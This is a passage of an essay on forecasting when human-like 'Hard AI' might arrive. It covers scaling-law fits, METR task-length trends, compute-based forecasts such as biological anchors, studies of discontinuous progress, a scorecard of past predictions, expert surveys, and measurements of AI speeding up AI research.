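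Forecasting Hard AI from loss assumes that human-like thought appears at some value of the loss and that training can reach that value. Even the lowest reachable value is uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the estimate of it rose from 1.69 to 1.82. By their estimate, no amount of computing power would bring the loss down to 1.81, a value the original fit allowed.

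### Length of task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives models the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the length that METR reports, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.8. The same curve would give GPT-5 a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

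The data on long tasks are thin. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from models moving through this easier range.

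METR published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

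An older rule of thumb fits the slower rate surprisingly well. In November 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Going from one second to forty hours (144,000 seconds) takes about 17 doublings, which over ten years is one every seven months. Ng was not measuring anything, so the fit may be partly luck.

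If the 40-hour figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the seven-month rate, it will take until early 2030. A forecaster who predicts Hard AI from this trend has to assume that longer tasks require more human-like thought. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason to doubt this. A test with 100 elementary school math questions takes a while, but it consists of 100 thirty-second tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that many projects lasting months are similar bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, without thinking any differently.

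The trend also comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. In November METR added some that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. These results show how well models perform now, but with only one round of judgment tasks, nobody can tell how fast they are improving at them.

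### Computing power

Another kind of forecast starts from the brain's computing power. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, calculated when computers could match this at low cost, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra developed a more elaborate version known as biological anchors. She made several guesses at how much computation training a transformative AI would take, based on quantities such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime or all the computation in evolution. She then estimated how fast available computation was growing and calculated when it would reach each guess. Her central date was in the early 2050s.

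A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the assumed growth rate. Suppose AI in 2020 needed 10¹² times more effective compute, a measure that counts both bigger training runs and more efficient algorithms. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra and, in a later model, Tom Davidson assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, which gives 2042. Actual growth was 10.7-fold a year, which gives 2032.

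Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computation go 30% further each year. The real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, and she had said that she spent less time on this number than on the others. Correcting it alone would move the simplified date to 2033. In 2025, John Crox put recent figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

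It is too early to conclude, as Alexander does, that Cotra's forecast was twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, and only other forecasts support the new date of 2030. Cotra was also forecasting AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which might come well after AGI. We can already check her inputs. She and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

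Such forecasts also assume that once there is enough computation, someone will have the right program to run on it. The best-known argument for this is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years, methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. In chess, for example, researchers who tried to program human understanding of the game lost to a system that relied on massive search.

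Sutton doesn't see the essay as an argument for scaling up LLMs, though many people took it as one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that LLMs imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that they lack real goals. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson, since LLMs depend heavily on human knowledge. He could therefore be right that computation wins in the end even if LLMs are not the method that wins.

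Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses hardware to forecast when the missing idea will be found. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so learning to be an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. Leading AI systems passed that figure around 2023 and still could not do everything people can, so he concludes that their algorithms are worse than the brain's. Skeptics of LLMs say something similar, but Erdil also estimates how long it will take to find a better algorithm.

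He guesses that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ to find the brain's algorithm. If the search is equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten in between, and developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors. The chance of success is then 16% to 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. The result assumes that the chance of discovery depends on the amount of computation, much as the estimates from waiting times assume that it depends on the number of years. Still, this model lets someone accept that Hard AI needs a new idea but reject premise 4.

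### How often trends jump

All these forecasts would fail if progress suddenly jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. In 2007, for example, the best chess program made just over five years' worth of progress at once. AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found that jumps of more than about ten years were rare.

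Katja Grace's *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) reported the finished study, which covered 37 trends, such as the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Ten events clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends had at least one jump this large, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. About 1.4% of new data points in a trend were jumps of this size.

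Of the ten events, the atomic bomb, which came from new physics, best fits the idea of a sudden Hard AI. It put the energy released per kilogram of explosive thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend. But several of the others, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, were just much larger versions of something familiar. AI companies already build bigger systems every year, so a jump of that kind is less likely in AI.

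AI Impacts reviewed the reasons to expect AGI to be an exception and found none convincing. One is that intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, an idea Byrnes shares. The group answers that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. Another is that a company could run millions of copies of the first AGI. That is true of any software, and it usually makes little difference because the new program replaces millions of copies of a slightly worse one.

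However, the study excludes any measure that rises from zero, because every new invention produces such a rise. If Hard AI differs in kind from what came before, its own measure would start at zero and be excluded. AI Impacts replies that anything important would also move some older, broader measure, such as the profit a company can make from given resources. That should hold for a machine that does people's work, but a machine could have a mind without increasing profits.

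Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it hard for a jump to count as large in a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would take them from one-hour tasks to tasks of 145,000 hours, or more than 70 working years. An overnight jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year would be astonishing, but it would count as only about six and a half years of progress.

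### Predictions that have come due

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), one of the most influential forecasts about AI and jobs, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It gave waiters a 94% chance of automation and mathematicians 4.7%. The forecast period is not quite over, but the ranking already looks wrong, because AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

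Erdil quotes their reasoning that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer who writes rules for every contingency. Systems that learn from data soon made this reasoning obsolete. He finds the same mistake in the economics of the late 2010s, when a popular book described AI as "prediction machines" and machine learning as an advance in statistics. The book forecast more and cheaper predictions, but a few years later AI systems were writing programs. Accepting premise 1 in its simplest form thus led people to a poor forecast.

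Believers in deep learning have also made wrong forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Gary Marcus's warnings are harder to score because he didn't specify a measure that would stop rising or a date by which it would stop. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning might well be approaching a wall, and in March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, less than nine months before ChatGPT came out. He was wrong if he meant that models would stop getting more useful, but he was right for years if he meant that they would go on making things up.

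Later in 2022 Marcus did much better, with five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

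He said he would lose if AI managed three of them. Robots are clearly not yet competent cooks. The systems of 2026 appear to meet the other four or come close, though people could disagree about what counts as "reliably" and "bug-free".

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis expected the probability of rival views to "evaporate by this year's end", which did not happen. METR's tests of judgment give some support to his prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalize much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. He also predicted that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI obtained in 2026, mostly from single prompts. But he also said that his other predictions might no longer hold if math was "solved". He did not say what would count as solved,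 so almost no result in mathematics could refute his forecast.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, published in 2025, Lunt made predictions for the end of 2027. He thinks LLMs are good at shallow thinking, such as recall and arithmetic, but bad at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. One prediction has come true early, since GPT-6 Astra can beat a variety of small games that it has never seen. Another, that AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", already looks wrong if mathematics counts. He also expected wide agreement by then that LLMs had reached a plateau, but METR's figures suggest they have not. No measurement could test his predictions that LLMs would be "still very stupid" and that nothing "particularly scary" would have happened.

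Some forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon are also vague. Amodei said in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, which would be true whether or not it came that year.

Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Paul Christiano, who expected smooth progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did not, gave different odds on an AI winning gold. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Lunt was answering, included a predicted score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. In a reply to tdo, another reader, Aaron Staley, compared this prediction with the actual score.

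| Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 8% (Christiano), at least 16% (Yudkowsky) | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Too fast |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | FrontierMath probably beaten by the end of 2025 | Hardest tier 31% in January 2026, 97.6% in September | Too fast |
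| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |

The Olympiad result favors Yudkowsky by only a factor of about two, because he had given it about twice the probability. Oddly, Ruthenis, the skeptic, was too optimistic about FrontierMath.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for an error. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100. At the current rate, 40 hours in November becomes about 52 by the new year, so her first guess was probably too low and her second too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had corrected downward instead, because he had earlier seen reasons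 to think models might reach eight hours by August 2025 and GPT-5 reached just over two.

These forecasts missed in both directions, usually by months. That is a respectable record for predicting test scores a year ahead, but much weaker evidence about dates decades away or abilities that models do not yet have. Erdil mentions that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the way to human level their fields had come in 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions in conversation, because nobody had a trend for them at the time.

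### What experts expect now

In a survey of 475 people for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before the best results of 2025 and 2026. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gave no date. According to the report, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

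The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. His forecast has changed little since 2011, when he wrote, partly on the basis of trends in computing power, that human-level AI would most likely come around 2025, with 2028 as his average. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the *Free Press Journal* report from October, but uses a stricter definition that requires the full range of human mental abilities.

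Hassabis has also said that AGI will probably need one or two more breakthroughs, so he accepts something like the first conclusion, at least for AGI, and still gives an early date. The 76% in the survey were answering whether scaling would be enough, not how soon the missing ideas would come, so their answer doesn't show that they expect a long wait.

Sarma and colleagues found in April 2026 that forecasts had moved earlier across methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now center on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the median date for machines that can take over every job is 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had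 no settled view of either date. Rewording a question changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The review treats agreement between the methods as stronger evidence than the result of any one method. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters read one another's work and had all seen ChatGPT. The forecasts also predict only when systems will have certain capabilities, so a skeptic about Hard AI could accept them all.

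### A trend in research itself

The trend that bears most directly on premise 4 is how well AI does AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents independently completed research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March and 46% in October, so the odds of success rose 2.9-fold in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the figure would reach 71% by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027.

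That calculation is not very reliable. It uses only two points, and the October average combines figures as different as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the trend understates the improvement if they now choose harder ones and overstates it if they have learned what agents are good at.

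OpenAI's agents also manage much shorter tasks than the models in METR's tests. They succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best models in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, and finds that figures on METR's scale are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's. He had to infer some of the METR figures from an index of other benchmarks, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

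A constant gap would not matter much, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and real work would follow the same curve 18 months later at METR's current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the internal figures rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to settle whether the gap is growing, but the comparison is worth continuing.

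Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

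Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require AI to speed up every part of research that progress depends on. AI already runs experiments and writes code, but in Epoch AI's test in October, models could not invent a training method as good as one that humans had devised and the models had not seen. If Hard AI needs a new idea, the most useful trend to track would be how often models propose training methods that researchers then adopt, but no company publishes that data.
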